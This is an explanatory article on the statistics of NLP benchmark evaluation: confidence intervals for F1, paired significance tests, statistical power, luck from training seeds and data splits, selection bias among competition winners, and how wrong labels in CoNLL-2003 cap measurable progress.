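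F1 scores can move by chance even on large test sets. In *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores*, Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021) calculated confidence intervals for a system that classifies sleep stages. It had a macro F1 of 0.805 on about 59,000 half-minute recordings, with an interval of only ±0.4 points. But the recordings came from just 62 people, about 950 each. If ρ, the correlation between recordings from the same person, were only 0.05, the interval should be about seven times as wide.

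Resampling documents doesn't capture how a model's answers vary from one run to the next. *AnnoCaseLaw* (2025), a benchmark of legal texts, states this limitation of its own intervals, which rest on 10,000 resamples of whole court opinions with the model's outputs held fixed. Running the model several times on each item and averaging the results reduces this part of the noise. In an example of Miller's, with right-or-wrong scores and questions of evenly spread difficulty, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half. More answers can't cut it by more than two thirds in this example, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

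### Why macro F1 is less stable

Macro F1 weights all classes equally, so large uncertainty in the scores of small classes makes the average uncertain too. In the earlier example, with an F1 of 0.956 on 450 people and 0.400 on 50 places, the formula above gives standard errors of 0.7 points for people and 6.2 for places. The macro average is 0.678, with a standard error of ½√(0.7² + 6.2²) = 3.1 points. Its interval is ±6.1 points, three times as wide as the micro average's interval on the same data.

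Suppose the system had got five more of the place names right, each time turning a miss and a false alarm into a correct answer. Micro F1 would rise by one point, from 0.90 to 0.91. Macro F1 would rise by five points, from 0.678 to 0.728, which could look like a major advance on a leaderboard.

Takahashi and colleagues derived delta-method formulas for confidence intervals around micro and macro F1, and the Python library confidenceinterval includes their method. (*Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening* uses it.) In their worked example, a classifier sorts 100 items into three classes, the smallest of which has seven items. Micro F1 is 0.87, with an interval from 0.804 to 0.936, and macro F1 is 0.69, with an interval from 0.562 to 0.817.

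The intervals for macro F1 are also less reliable than those for micro F1 on small test sets. Takahashi and colleagues simulated a million test sets at each of several sizes, with one class making up 80% of the items. At 50 items, the 95% interval contained the true value 94% of the time for micro F1 but only 86% of the time for macro F1. At 500 items, both were close to 95%. André and colleagues found a similar gap when they simulated test sets from the outputs of 19 real models on 12 medical image classification tasks. Intervals for accuracy reached 94% coverage with about 50 images, while those for balanced accuracy, which averages recall over the classes, needed three times as many.

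Bootstrapping macro F1 is also difficult because a rare class can be missing from a resample. If items are drawn individually, a class with one gold item is missing from about 37% of resamples, a class with two from about 14%, and a class with five from fewer than 1%. The researcher has to decide what F1 to give the missing class. *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of forecasting in clinical assessments, counts it as zero, which keeps the number of classes constant but lowers the resampled scores. Leaving the class out avoids lowering the scores, but then resamples average over different classes.

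Some researchers make micro F1 their main measure. *Reproducible Synthetic Clinical Letters for Seizure Frequency Information Extraction* (2026) does so because several of its categories have very few examples. Micro F1 is steadier, but if the rare categories matter, it is better to collect more examples of them, or at least to report each class's F1 and number of gold items.

### Small test sets

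All the formulas so far rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent values follow a bell curve. Miller recommends this approach for language-model evaluations with many questions, and considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the measure is complicated. An F1 computed from pooled counts is arguably a complicated measure.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many new benchmarks are too small for the usual standard error formula. If a system gets 20 out of 20 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which would mean that its true accuracy is certainly 100%. Wilson's interval (1927) avoids this problem. It includes each possible true accuracy that would make the observed score unsurprising, using the standard error implied by that accuracy. For 20 out of 20, the interval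 runs from 84% to 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Wilson's interval and a Bayesian one both did well. For F1, the bootstrap also fell short. They recommend a Bayesian method that adds one to each of the counts TP, FP, FN and TN (true negatives), draws many plausible sets of underlying proportions, and computes F1 for each. Name-finding tasks have no natural count of true negatives, but F1 doesn't depend on it. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) similarly adds one to each count before bootstrapping.

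The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian intervals. In the main experiments, Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies evenly from 0 to 100%. Their Bayesian method assumes exactly this distribution beforehand, so it was bound to have the right coverage on average. The even spread also includes many accuracies near 0 or 100%, where the bell curve fits worst. They also repeated the experiments with other distributions and report that the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual ones.

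Lam and colleagues tested confidence intervals for F1 with a true value of 0.80 and half of the items positive. The delta-method interval had 90.5% coverage with 25 items and 94.1% with 100, while coverage for Wilson-type intervals stayed close to 95%. The simplest Wilson-type method computes Wilson's interval for p, the number of true positives divided by the total of true positives, false positives and misses, and converts both ends to F1 with 2p / (1 + p). On a real test set with 77 true positives, 44 false positives and 10 misses, the delta method gave 0.674 to 0.807 and the converted Wilson interval was 0.669 to 0.801, so the choice of method made almost no practical difference.

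A larger disagreement is over whether the number of positives in a test set should be treated as fixed. Hsu, Liu and Shyr (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis*, report that the delta-method intervals of Lam and colleagues are too wide when recall is high and precision is low. With 60 positives among 150 items, a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.6, the delta-method interval was 16 points wide, while their own was 12 points wide and still had coverage close to 95%. But Hsu and colleagues keep the number of positives the same in every simulated test set, while Lam and colleagues let it vary. The narrower interval is right if the organisers would always collect 60 positives, and the wider one is right if they would gather 150 new items however many were positive. In the example of 500 names with balanced precision and recall, fixing the number of names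 lowers the standard error only from 1.00 to 0.97 points.

Miller and Bowyer et al. both accept the usual formulas for thousands of independent questions, so they disagree less than the title of the later paper suggests. At 100 questions, a coverage of 92.5% means the interval is about a tenth too narrow, whereas ignoring shared passages on DROP made the interval too narrow by a factor of three. On all but the smallest test sets, finding out which items belong together therefore matters more than choosing between a normal and a Bayesian interval.

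## Is the top system really better than the second?

The top two systems in BioCreAtIvE's gene-name task had F1 scores of 0.832 and 0.826. Because both systems worked on the same sentences, a paired test can compare them item by item. Such a test can often confirm a lead about half as large as the two scores' 95% intervals would need to avoid overlapping, so the common practice of calling overlapping intervals a tie is too strict.

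### Why overlapping intervals mislead

Two scores can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap. Suppose two systems score slightly above and slightly below 90% on 500 questions. The 95% interval around each score is about ±2.6 points, so the intervals overlap until the gap reaches about 5.2 points. But a gap of 3.7 points would be significant at the usual 5% level, even if each system had answered a separate set of 500 questions. Checking for overlap adds the two margins of error, as if both scores were off by the full margin in opposite directions. Independent errors combine as the root of the sum of their squares, √(2.6² + 2.6²) ≈ 3.7.

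When the systems answer the same questions, the threshold is usually lower still. If the test happens to contain many hard questions, both scores drop and the gap between them hardly changes. Yeh (2000), in *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences*, gives the general formula:

SE_gap² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂

The correlation between two systems' results, r, is 0 if they succeed and fail independently and 1 if they succeed and fail on exactly the same items. Yeh measured it for programs that find grammatical relations, such as the subject of a verb. For two quite different programs, r was between 0.29 and 0.53 in nine of ten comparisons. For variants of a single program, it was positive in all 40 comparisons and at least 0.5 in 37 of them. Assuming independence makes the standard error of the difference between two systems' scores 41% too large when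 r is 0.5, and more than twice too large when r is 0.8.

*We need to talk about standard splits* (Gorman and Bedrick, 2019) compared programs that label each word with its part of speech. The Stanford tagger had an accuracy of 97.35% (interval 97.26% to 97.44%), and NLP4J had 97.42% (interval 97.33% to 97.50%). The intervals overlap by more than half their width, yet a paired test on the roughly 130,000 words found a significant difference.

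If two systems' confidence intervals don't overlap, the difference between their scores is statistically significant, because the standard error of the difference can never be larger than the sum of the two separate standard errors.

### Counting the disagreements

The simplest paired test for accuracy is McNemar's test. It uses only the items that exactly one system got right, since the others don't contribute to the gap. If the systems are equally good, each of these items is like a coin toss, and about half should favor each system. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if the systems are equally good. By convention, a difference is significant if p is below 0.05.

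The lead needed for significance depends on how many items the two systems disagree on. Suppose they disagree on 40 of 500 items. If the first is right on 26 of these and the second on 14, the p-value is 0.08. At 27 to 13 it is 0.04, so the smallest significant lead is 14 items, or 2.8 points. If they disagree on only 10 items, a split of 8 to 2 is not significant (p = 0.11) but 9 to 1 is (p = 0.02), so the smallest significant lead is 8 items, or 1.6 points.

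As a rule of thumb, a lead is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 × √D items, where D is the number of items that only one of the two systems gets right. On a 500-item test, a lead of 10 items, or 2 points, is significant if D is 20 but not if D is 40, so no single threshold in points works for every comparison on a benchmark. Two versions of the same system usually make many of the same mistakes, so a small gap between them can be significant even if the same gap between unrelated systems may well be due to chance.

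If two systems at 90% made independent errors, they would disagree on about 90 of the 500 items. The rule of thumb would then give about 3.7 points, the same as for separate test sets, so pairing would bring no benefit.

McNemar's test, like any paired test, needs each system's individual answers, but published totals can be enough when the gap is large. On 500 independent questions, a system scoring 90% makes 50 errors and one scoring 94% makes 30. They can disagree on at most 80 questions, and a lead of 20 is significant even then, so the overlap between their errors doesn't affect the conclusion. For smaller gaps, the result depends on the overlap, and testing them requires the individual answers.

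### Paired tests for F1

McNemar's test also works for recall, because each gold name is an item that a system either finds or misses. It doesn't work for F1, which also depends on false alarms. Yeh used approximate randomisation, which works for almost any score:

1. Calculate the difference in F1 between the two systems.
2. Collect every answer, right or wrong, that only one of the systems gave.
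3. Toss a coin for each of these answers to decide which system gets it, and calculate the difference in F1 again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one.
5. The p-value is (count + 1) / (number of shuffles + 1).

If the two systems are equally good, it shouldn't matter which of them gave which answer, so randomly swapping their answers and recomputing the difference in scores many times shows how large a gap can arise by chance.

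In Yeh's worked example, two methods looked for 103 grammatical relations. Method I had an F1 of 47.5% and method II had 35.2%. Both methods found 19 of the relations, only method I found another 28, and only method II found another 6. Method I also gave 43 wrong answers that method II didn't, and method II gave 9 that method I didn't. In total, 86 answers came from only one method, and the test shuffles these between the two. In 1,048,576 shuffles, method I led by at least the original 12.3 points 14,794 times, so p = 0.014. This test is one-sided because it counts only leads for method I. Counting leads in either direction would roughly double the p-value, and the difference would still be significant.

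The same data show that an unpaired test can miss a difference between two methods. Method II had higher precision, 64% against 49%. A standard chi-squared test, which treats the two sets of answers as independent, gave a p-value between 0.10 and 0.20. The two-sided randomisation test gave a p-value below 0.04.

Yeh warned that all these tests assume independent items. When errors cluster within documents, the remedy is to keep each document whole, as with the interval around a single score. *A cascade of classifiers for extracting medication information from discharge summaries* swapped the two systems' outputs for whole records at a time, 10,000 times.

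The paired bootstrap is the other common method. It resamples the test set as for a single score, but scores both systems on each draw and records the difference. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the differences form an interval for the gap. If the interval excludes zero, the gap is significant. Reimers and Gurevych (2018) used a bootstrap test with 10,000 samples in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions* and reported similar results from approximate randomisation.

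The bootstrap has the advantage of showing how large the gap might be. In the example with 27 wins to 13, the interval around the 2.8-point lead runs from about 0.3 to 5.3 points. The first system is probably better, but the improvement could be trivial or substantial.

### How small a difference can a test set detect?

A test set is large enough to separate two systems if it gives a statistical test enough power, which is the probability of detecting a true difference of a given size. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that the test has a chosen probability, usually 80%, of detecting.

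The minimum detectable difference is larger than the smallest significant lead. If two systems disagree on 40 of 500 items, the smallest significant lead is 2.8 points. But if the true difference were exactly 2.8 points, the observed lead would be smaller than that on about half of all test sets. The true difference must be about 3.5 points for the comparison to have an 80% chance of producing a significant result.

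In an example from *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020), two models agree on 90% of 500 test items. One is truly 2 points better, so it wins on 6% of items and loses on 4%. McNemar's test detects this difference only about 25% of the time. With 2,000 items, it does so nearly 80% of the time.

Low power also inflates the gains that reach significance. When the two systems disagree on about 50 of 500 items, a lead must be at least about 2.8 points to be significant, so every significant lead overstates the true gain of 2 points. In the simulation, significant leads averaged 1.9 times the true gain with 500 items and 1.1 times with 2,000. If researchers mostly publish significant results, many published gains from small test sets will therefore shrink when somebody repeats the experiment.

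Card and colleagues estimated minimum detectable differences for GLUE, a widely used set of language-understanding tests, against the best models of May 2020. They compared these with the average gain in papers that claimed a new record:

| Test | Items | Minimum detectable gain (points) | Average claimed gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
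| SST-2 (opinions in film reviews) | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| MNLI, matched (the same, in several genres) | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the three smallest tests, the average claimed gain was well below what the test could reliably detect. Card and colleagues suggested enlarging or retiring MRPC and SST-2. The best model on WNLI already scored 94.5%, so even a perfect system would have led by only 5.5 points, barely more than the smallest gain the test could reliably detect. The larger tests could detect their average claimed gains, but those averages included comparisons with older, weaker models, and later gains were likely to be smaller.

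Most of the papers reported no significance test on the test set. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the claimed improvements came from comparisons with adequate statistical power. That estimate depends on a model that predicts how often two systems agree, because the papers didn't publish individual answers.

Results from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, suggest that predicting statistical power from validation results can be useful. Of 143 leaderboard submissions, 19 had improved enough on the validation data to give at least 80% power. Of those 19, 14 (74%) were significantly better than the previous best on the test data.

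Power calculations are most useful before an experiment, when organisers can still collect more items. Power calculated afterwards from the observed gap adds no information, because it is just the p-value in another form.

### Luck in training

A paired test on a fixed test set compares two trained models, but papers usually make the broader claim that one method of building models is better than another. Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, which depend on a number called the random seed. The same method can therefore produce a better or worse model by luck.

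Reimers and Gurevych measured how often the random seed alone produces a significant difference by comparing a method with itself. They trained the same network 100,000 times on each of seven language tasks, changing only the seed, then randomly split the models into two equal groups and compared them as if they came from different methods. A test at the 5% level should find a significant difference in about 5% of such comparisons. On English named-entity recognition (CoNLL-2003), it found one in 31.0% of pairs, and across the seven tasks the rate ranged from 10.7% to 34.5%.

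Researchers often train several models and submit the one with the best development score, so Reimers and Gurevych also compared the best of 50 models with the best of another 50. On CoNLL-2003, 21.7% of these pairs still differed significantly. Selection helped only a little because a model's development score predicted its test score poorly (rank correlation 0.23).

The significance test correctly detected a difference in quality between two networks trained with different seeds. The mistake is to conclude that the better network's method is superior. On CoNLL-2003, a gap of about 0.42 F1 points between two models was typically enough for significance, but 5% of the gaps between single runs of the same method were larger than 0.83 points. When the best of 50 runs was compared instead, 5% of the gaps were larger than 0.67 points.

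They recommend training each method several times and comparing the distributions of scores. If scores roughly follow a bell curve across seeds, the figure of 0.83 implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. Averaging ten runs of each method would then reduce the chance gap from 0.83 to about 0.26 points. A paired test is still necessary, because averaging wouldn't remove the luck in which test items the organisers chose.

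Steven Bethard argued in 2022 that researchers should tune the seed like any other setting instead of treating it as noise. That is reasonable for someone who only wants a good model to use. Luck in training is also irrelevant to someone choosing between two finished models, because only the difference between those models matters. But the best-of-50 experiment is a form of such tuning, and it still produced false differences between methods four times as often as it should have.

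### Luck in the split and in the choice of data

Many benchmarks have one standard split of their texts into training, development and test sets, which everyone uses. Gorman and Bedrick tested whether the ranking of six part-of-speech taggers depended on the split. On the standard split of the Penn Treebank, a collection of Wall Street Journal articles, every pair of taggers differed significantly. They then split the collection at random 20 times, and retrained and compared the taggers each time.

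Most of the ranking held up. The best tagger, Flair, significantly beat the second-best in all 20 splits. Stanford had significantly beaten a tagger called LAPOS on the standard split, but it did so in only one of the 20 splits, and in none of the splits of OntoNotes, a partly overlapping collection with newly checked labels.

Gorman and Bedrick suggest that Stanford's advantage was overfitted to the standard split. On the Penn Treebank, the evidence for this is weaker than the count of one significant result in 20 random splits implies. The paper used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each split needed a p-value below 0.0025. Stanford scored lower than LAPOS in only two of the 20 splits, so it probably does have a small advantage on this collection. The evidence is stronger on OntoNotes, where Stanford scored lower in 14 of 20 splits.

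Random splits make the test easier when they put sentences from one article in both the training and the test set. The word "asbestos", for instance, appears 15 times in a single training article of the standard split but only once in the test set, and a random split would spread it more evenly. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues argue in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) that random splits, like standard ones, give overoptimistic scores, and that benchmarks should ideally have several independent test sets. Random splits can still show whether a ranking is stable within one collection, but new texts are needed to show whether it extends beyond that collection.

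A model's score varies both from run to run and with the choice of test questions, and the two add to its total uncertainty. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, measured both for four language models that answered questions in several languages. They sampled five answers to each question to estimate the variation between runs, and resampled the questions to estimate the variation due to the test set. For aya-expanse-8B, the standard deviation within a language averaged 0.76 F1 points from run to run, 1.24 points from the choice of questions, and 1.47 points in total. Counting only the variation from the questions would have made the intervals around its scores about 16% too narrow.

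The choice of languages mattered far more. The same model's scores had a standard deviation of 12 points between languages. Part of this variation cancels out when two models answer questions in the same languages, but the gap between models also varied. Aya-expanse-8B beat gemma2-9B by 42 points in English and by 16 in Chinese, with standard errors of only about 2 points for those gaps. A precise average over a fixed list of languages therefore doesn't guarantee a similar lead in a language outside the list.

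### The best of many entrants

The comparison so far applies to two systems chosen in advance. Competition organizers pick the winner after seeing the scores, and the winning score is partly luck. If 20 systems are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score will on average be 1.9 standard errors above the system's true accuracy. On 500 questions with a true accuracy of 90%, that is about 2.5 points, so the winner would score about 92.5%. Its expected score on new questions would be 90% again, even without any overfitting.

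The systems in a competition answer the same questions, which reduces this bias. If the questions happen to be easy, all the scores rise together, which doesn't affect who wins. If the results of each pair of systems have a correlation of r, the spread that decides the winner is multiplied by √(1 − r). At r = 0.36, the best of 20 systems would appear about 1.5 standard errors too good, or 2.0 points in the example.

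Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, simulated larger competitions. When 1,000 independent classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 90%, were tested on 3,000 items, the best had an expected score of 91.7%. They also estimated a correlation of 0.36 between classifiers from image recognition models, and with that correlation the expected best score was 91.4%. With only 100 independent classifiers, the best would still be expected to score about 91.35%.

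Their title comes from the extreme case of guessing fair coin tosses, which nobody can predict. One guesser has only a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 of 20 tosses right. Among 1,000 guessers, there is an 18% chance that at least one will do so, and that person could appear to have found a way to predict coin tosses.

An inflated record can also hide real progress. Møllersen and Holsbø considered a new classifier with a true accuracy of about 91.1%. Its lead over any one of the 1,000 independent classifiers would be statistically significant if both scored at their true accuracy. But it would have only a 10% chance of reaching the expected top score among the 1,000, which is inflated by luck.

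Møllersen and Holsbø also analysed a 2024 competition on Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests, in which 3,558 teams classified people by obesity risk. The winner had an accuracy of 91.16% on 13,840 items, and 921 teams had scores within the 95% interval around that result. After correcting for selection, they estimated the true accuracy of the best system at 90.5%. The actual value is unknown, but the same correction left the estimate too high in their simulations, so luck may have raised the winning score by more than this estimate implies.

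Comparing every pair of 20 systems takes 190 tests. If all the systems are equally good, about nine or ten of those tests will show a difference at the 5% level by chance. An organiser who only wants to compare the winner with the other 19 could use the Bonferroni correction and require a p-value below 0.0026. In the example with 40 disagreements on 500 items, the winner would then need a split of 30 to 10, which raises the required lead from 2.8 to 4.0 points.

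The correction makes false winners rarer but reduces statistical power, so a real lead is harder to confirm when there are many entrants. *Analysis of Systems' Performance in Natural Language Processing Competitions* (Nava-Muñoz, Graff and Escalante, 2024) offers organisers a method that combines such corrections with confidence intervals, and applies it to eight competitions.

### How shared tasks report ties

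Organisers can sort systems into tiers instead of ranking them from first to last, with each tier containing systems that the benchmark can't separate. Tiers can be hard to define because system A may be tied with B, and B with C, while A is significantly better than C.

The organisers of i2b2's 2008 challenge on medical records grouped teams into colour bands. According to n2c2's *Challenge Results*, teams in the same band did not differ significantly, and each team went into the highest band possible. In the example, B would share the top band with A, and C would go into the second. This gives a simple ranking but hides the tie between B and C. A reader could easily assume that teams in neighbouring bands differ significantly when they don't.

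Overlapping groups avoid this problem. *Overview of the ID, EPI and REL tasks of BioNLP Shared Task* has a diagram of results from a 2011 competition on finding descriptions of chemical changes to proteins and DNA. Each outline in the diagram surrounds a set of systems that did not differ significantly. A system can be inside more than one outline, so B would share one with A and another with C. Systems that share no outline differ at the 5% level. The diagram shows the result for every pair, but it would be hard to read with dozens of entrants.

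A more recent approach calculates how uncertain each rank is. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 27 teams built systems to find false statements in descriptions of images. The organisers resampled the test set 25,000 times and ranked all the systems each time. A system's rank interval covers the middle 95% of its ranks. In English, the winning team, TÜRKSAT, had a score of 0.433, a mean rank of 2.9 and a rank interval from 1 to 10.

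The organisers also report how often neighbouring teams swapped places in the resamples. In English, the runner-up, vroom-vroom, beat TÜRKSAT in 45% of them, so the order of the top two was close to chance. (The paper's text describes these percentages as the higher-ranked team's chance of winning, but the scores only make sense if they are the lower-ranked team's.) In Chinese, vroom-vroom came first, and the runner-up beat it in 35% of resamples.

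Outranking probabilities are easy to understand, but they are not p-values. If the lower team wins 10% of the resamples, the higher team is probably better, but its lead would not be statistically significant by the usual standard.

The published rank intervals are probably too wide. The competition's baseline marked nothing as false, so it scored 1 on descriptions without errors and 0 on all the others. Its average in English was 0.155. With about 1,200 items, an ordinary bootstrap would give an interval from about 0.13 to 0.18, but the paper reports 0.03 to 0.30, which is typical of a few dozen independent items. With narrower intervals, the top three English teams, at 0.433, 0.425 and 0.417, would probably still be tied, but the tenth, at 0.324, would probably no longer have a realistic chance of being first.

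## When do wrong labels stop a benchmark from improving?

Wrong labels stop a benchmark from improving when they account for most of the mistakes that the best systems still seem to make. If 5% of the gold labels are wrong, a test can still show that a system scoring 80% is better than one scoring 70%. The test becomes unreliable when scores are near 95%, because a better system may gain nothing or even lose points.

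### The noise ceiling

Let e be the share of gold labels that are wrong, a the share of soundly labelled items that a system gets right, and m the share of wrong labels that its answers match. Then

score = (1 − e) × a + e × m

A perfect system has a = 1 and m = 0, so it scores 1 − e. This is the noise ceiling, which is 95% if e is 5%. Real systems can score above it, but only by matching wrong labels. (The same arithmetic covers faulty tests in code benchmarks and word-sense data that researchers later relabelled.)

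No system can predict random label errors, such as misclicks, so they lower all scores and slightly shrink the gaps between them. If there are many possible answers, systems rarely match a wrong label, so m is close to zero and each gap shrinks by the factor 1 − e. With 5% of labels wrong, two systems at 97% and 96% on the correctly labelled items would score 92.15% and 91.2%, a gap of 0.95 points. If there are only two possible answers, a system that gets a mislabelled item wrong always matches its label, so the gap shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e, to 0.90 points. The systems stay in the same order in both cases.

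Systematic errors are more harmful because systems can learn them. The same people usually label the training and test data, with the same habits. *CrossWeigh* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from CoNLL-2003, the competition on finding names in news stories. In one training sentence, the annotators had marked only "Tel Aviv" in the name of the sports club Maccabi Tel Aviv. A tagger called Flair made the same mistake on a similar test sentence in all five training runs. This counted as an error because the test label was right, but Flair would have got credit if the annotators had made the same mistake there.

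Such errors can reverse a ranking. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong and two systems perform as follows:

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the sound items | 97% | 96% |
| Matches with the wrong labels | 10% | 40% |
| Score | 92.65% | 93.20% |

X is more accurate on the correctly labeled items, but Y scores 0.55 points higher overall. If both systems are right whenever their answer differs from a wrong label, correcting the labels would put X at 96.65% and Y at 94.2%.

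A worse system can outscore a better one if it matches enough of the wrong labels. Its lead on the mislabelled items must be more than (1 − e)/e times its deficit on the correctly labelled ones, where e is the fraction of labels that are wrong. With 5% wrong labels, this factor is 19, so a system that is one point behind on the correctly labelled items would need a lead of more than 19 points on the mislabelled ones. With 37% wrong labels, a lead of about 1.7 points would be enough. Rankings are therefore fairly robust when errors are rare, except among systems that are almost tied.

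### The CoNLL-2003 plateau

The best entry in the 2003 competition had an F1 of 88.76% on the English test set, according to Reiss, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Incorrect Labels in the CoNLL-2003 Corpus*. Wang and colleagues later ran six newer systems, five times each, on both the original labels and their own corrected ones:

| System | Year | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
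| LSTM-CRF | 2016 | 90.64 | 91.47 |
| LSTM-CNNs-CRF | 2016 | 90.65 | 91.87 |
| VanillaNER | 2018 | 91.44 | 92.32 |
| ELMo | 2018 | 92.28 | 93.42 |
| Flair | 2018 | 92.87 | 93.89 |
| Pooled Flair | 2019 | 93.14 | 94.13 |

After that, progress slowed. Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos (2024), in *CoNLL#*, report that results have plateaued since 2021. They ran three of the best models themselves and got scores of 93.64% for FLERT, 93.88% for ASP-T0-3B and 94.44% for LUKE. With about 5,600 names in the test set, each score has a margin of error of roughly half a point, so the benchmark could barely separate the three models.

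Researchers had already suspected the labels for some time. Wang and colleagues trained five annotators on the original guidelines and had two of them check each of the test set's 3,453 sentences by hand, without using a model to flag suspicious labels. The team corrected 186 sentences (5.38% of the sentences, not of the names). After the corrections, the scores of all six systems rose by 0.8 to 1.2 points.

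The order of the systems did not change, although the two from 2016, which had been tied, now differed by 0.4 points. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that the corrected set may separate systems better. But one of the two systems had a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs, so the gap could easily be chance.

Wang and colleagues deliberately left some oddities uncorrected. In fixtures such as "MINNESOTA AT MILWAUKEE", the original annotators had labelled the visiting team as an organisation and the home team as a place, with only one exception in more than 100 cases. Systems trained on this data learn the convention, so changing it only in the test set would have penalised them for following it. The researchers also left wrong sentence and word boundaries in place.

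### What counts as an error?

Reiss and colleagues looked for errors in the whole corpus with groups of deliberately mediocre models. Accurate models are bad at this because they have also learned its wrong labels. One group was the 16 original competition entries, and the team trained two more groups of 17 models each. People then reviewed the labels that most models in a group disagreed with. Of 3,182 flagged labels, 850 were wrong, and the reviewers found another 470 errors nearby. Of these 1,320 errors, 421 were in the test set, which is 7.5% of the names in that set.

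Scores fell on the labels of Reiss and colleagues. Pooled Flair dropped from 93.22% to 92.56%, although it had gained a full point on the labels of Wang and colleagues, and all 16 competition entries lost between 0.2 and 1.3 points. This is probably because Reiss and colleagues changed labelling conventions as well as correcting errors. Rueda and colleagues point out that the new labels treat national teams and the home teams in fixtures as organisations, contrary to what the systems had learned. After retraining on the corrected training data, Pooled Flair reached 94.04%.

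Reiss and colleagues report that the ranking of the competition entries stayed the same, but in their table the fifth and sixth entries swap places and the eighth drops to tenth. Each system that dropped was within half a point of those that overtook it.

The choice of conventions also determines the noise ceiling. If each of the 421 errors causes one miss and one false alarm for a perfect system, the ceiling of the original test set is about 92.5%, and a perfect system would have ranked below leaders such as LUKE, which scored 94.44%. Wang and colleagues changed the labels of only 309 words, which puts the ceiling between 94.5% and 97%.

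Rücker and Akbik (2023), in *CLEANCONLL*, corrected the corpus of Reiss and colleagues further. They first added links from names to Wikipedia pages, most of them from an existing data set. The links make many errors obvious. For example, if "China" in a football report links to the national team's page, it should be labelled as an organisation. They then ran three rounds of checks in which models predicted labels for names that were not in their training data, and people reviewed the disagreements. The first round flagged 1,020 cases and led to 521 corrections.

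In total, they changed 7.0% of the labels in the original corpus and 9.4% of those in the test set. They would have changed 14.9% of the corpus labels if they had not restored the old convention of labeling adjectives such as "Italian" as "miscellaneous" at the end. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the labeling rules used to measure it.

Rücker and Akbik trained four models on each version of the corpus:

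| Model | Original | Wang and colleagues | Reiss and colleagues | Rücker and Akbik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flair | 92.77 | 93.75 | 92.92 | 94.21 |
| ACE | 93.56 | 94.77 | 93.48 | 95.89 |
| Biaffine | 93.84 | 95.00 | 94.34 | 97.08 |
| FLERT | 93.94 | 95.28 | 94.32 | 96.98 |

The top two models swap places, but they are only 0.1 points apart on both the original and the newest labels. The best model's lead over Flair grows from 1.2 points on the original labels to 2.9 on the newest. Removing random errors from 9.4% of the labels would have widened that lead to only 1.3 points. The rest of the increase must have other causes, such as cleaner training data, which may have helped the stronger models more.

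Rücker and Akbik also examined 100 of FLERT's apparent errors on each version. On the original labels, 47 were correct answers scored as wrong. The number fell to 31 on the version by Reiss and colleagues and to 6 on Rücker and Akbik's own version. Some disputes remain, such as whether "Florida Supreme Court" is one name or two, and whether "Atlanta" in "the flight to Atlanta" is a city or an airport.

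Rueda and colleagues took a more conservative approach and kept to the original guidelines. They compared three earlier corrections of the test set, resolved the disagreements between them, and repaired the remaining broken sentences and words. Without retraining, FLERT rose to 95.98%, ASP-T0-3B to 96.50% and LUKE to 97.10%, and their ranking stayed the same.

Most of the remaining errors on this version were real mistakes by the models. The models did worst on economic news, especially tables of prices full of obscure acronyms and capitalised words that aren't names. They also had trouble telling where names begin and end. All three treated "UK Department of Transport" as one name, although the guidelines require two.

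Both projects report top scores of about 97%, but they use different labels. Rueda and colleagues count 622 words on which their labels differ from Rücker and Akbik's, and only 457 on which their labels differ from the original ones.

Wrong labels probably explain about half of the distance between the plateau and a perfect score. At an F1 of 94%, FLERT was 6 points short, and nearly half of its apparent errors were correct answers. That leaves about 3 points of real errors, so progress was still possible, but it had become hard to see. A model that fixed a tenth of those real errors would gain only 0.3 points, less than the roughly 0.4 that Reimers and Gurevych found was typically necessary for a significant difference on this test set. (Whether systems had also overfitted the old test set is a separate question, which other researchers studied with newly collected news stories.)

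### Do corrections favour the models that found the errors?

Checking every label is expensive, so most projects use models to select which ones people review. But reviewers then see only the labels that differ from the models' predictions. If a model reproduces a wrong label, nobody reviews that label, and the model's answer is still scored as correct.

Correcting only the labels a model disagrees with can inflate its score substantially. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 50 of them with wrong labels. Model A reproduces 15 of the wrong labels, answers the other 35 mislabeled items correctly, and makes 30 mistakes on the correctly labeled items, so its true accuracy is 95.5%. Reviewers check the 65 items where A disagrees with the label and correct the 35 wrong labels among them. A now scores 97.0%, because the 15 wrong answers that match wrong labels still count as correct.

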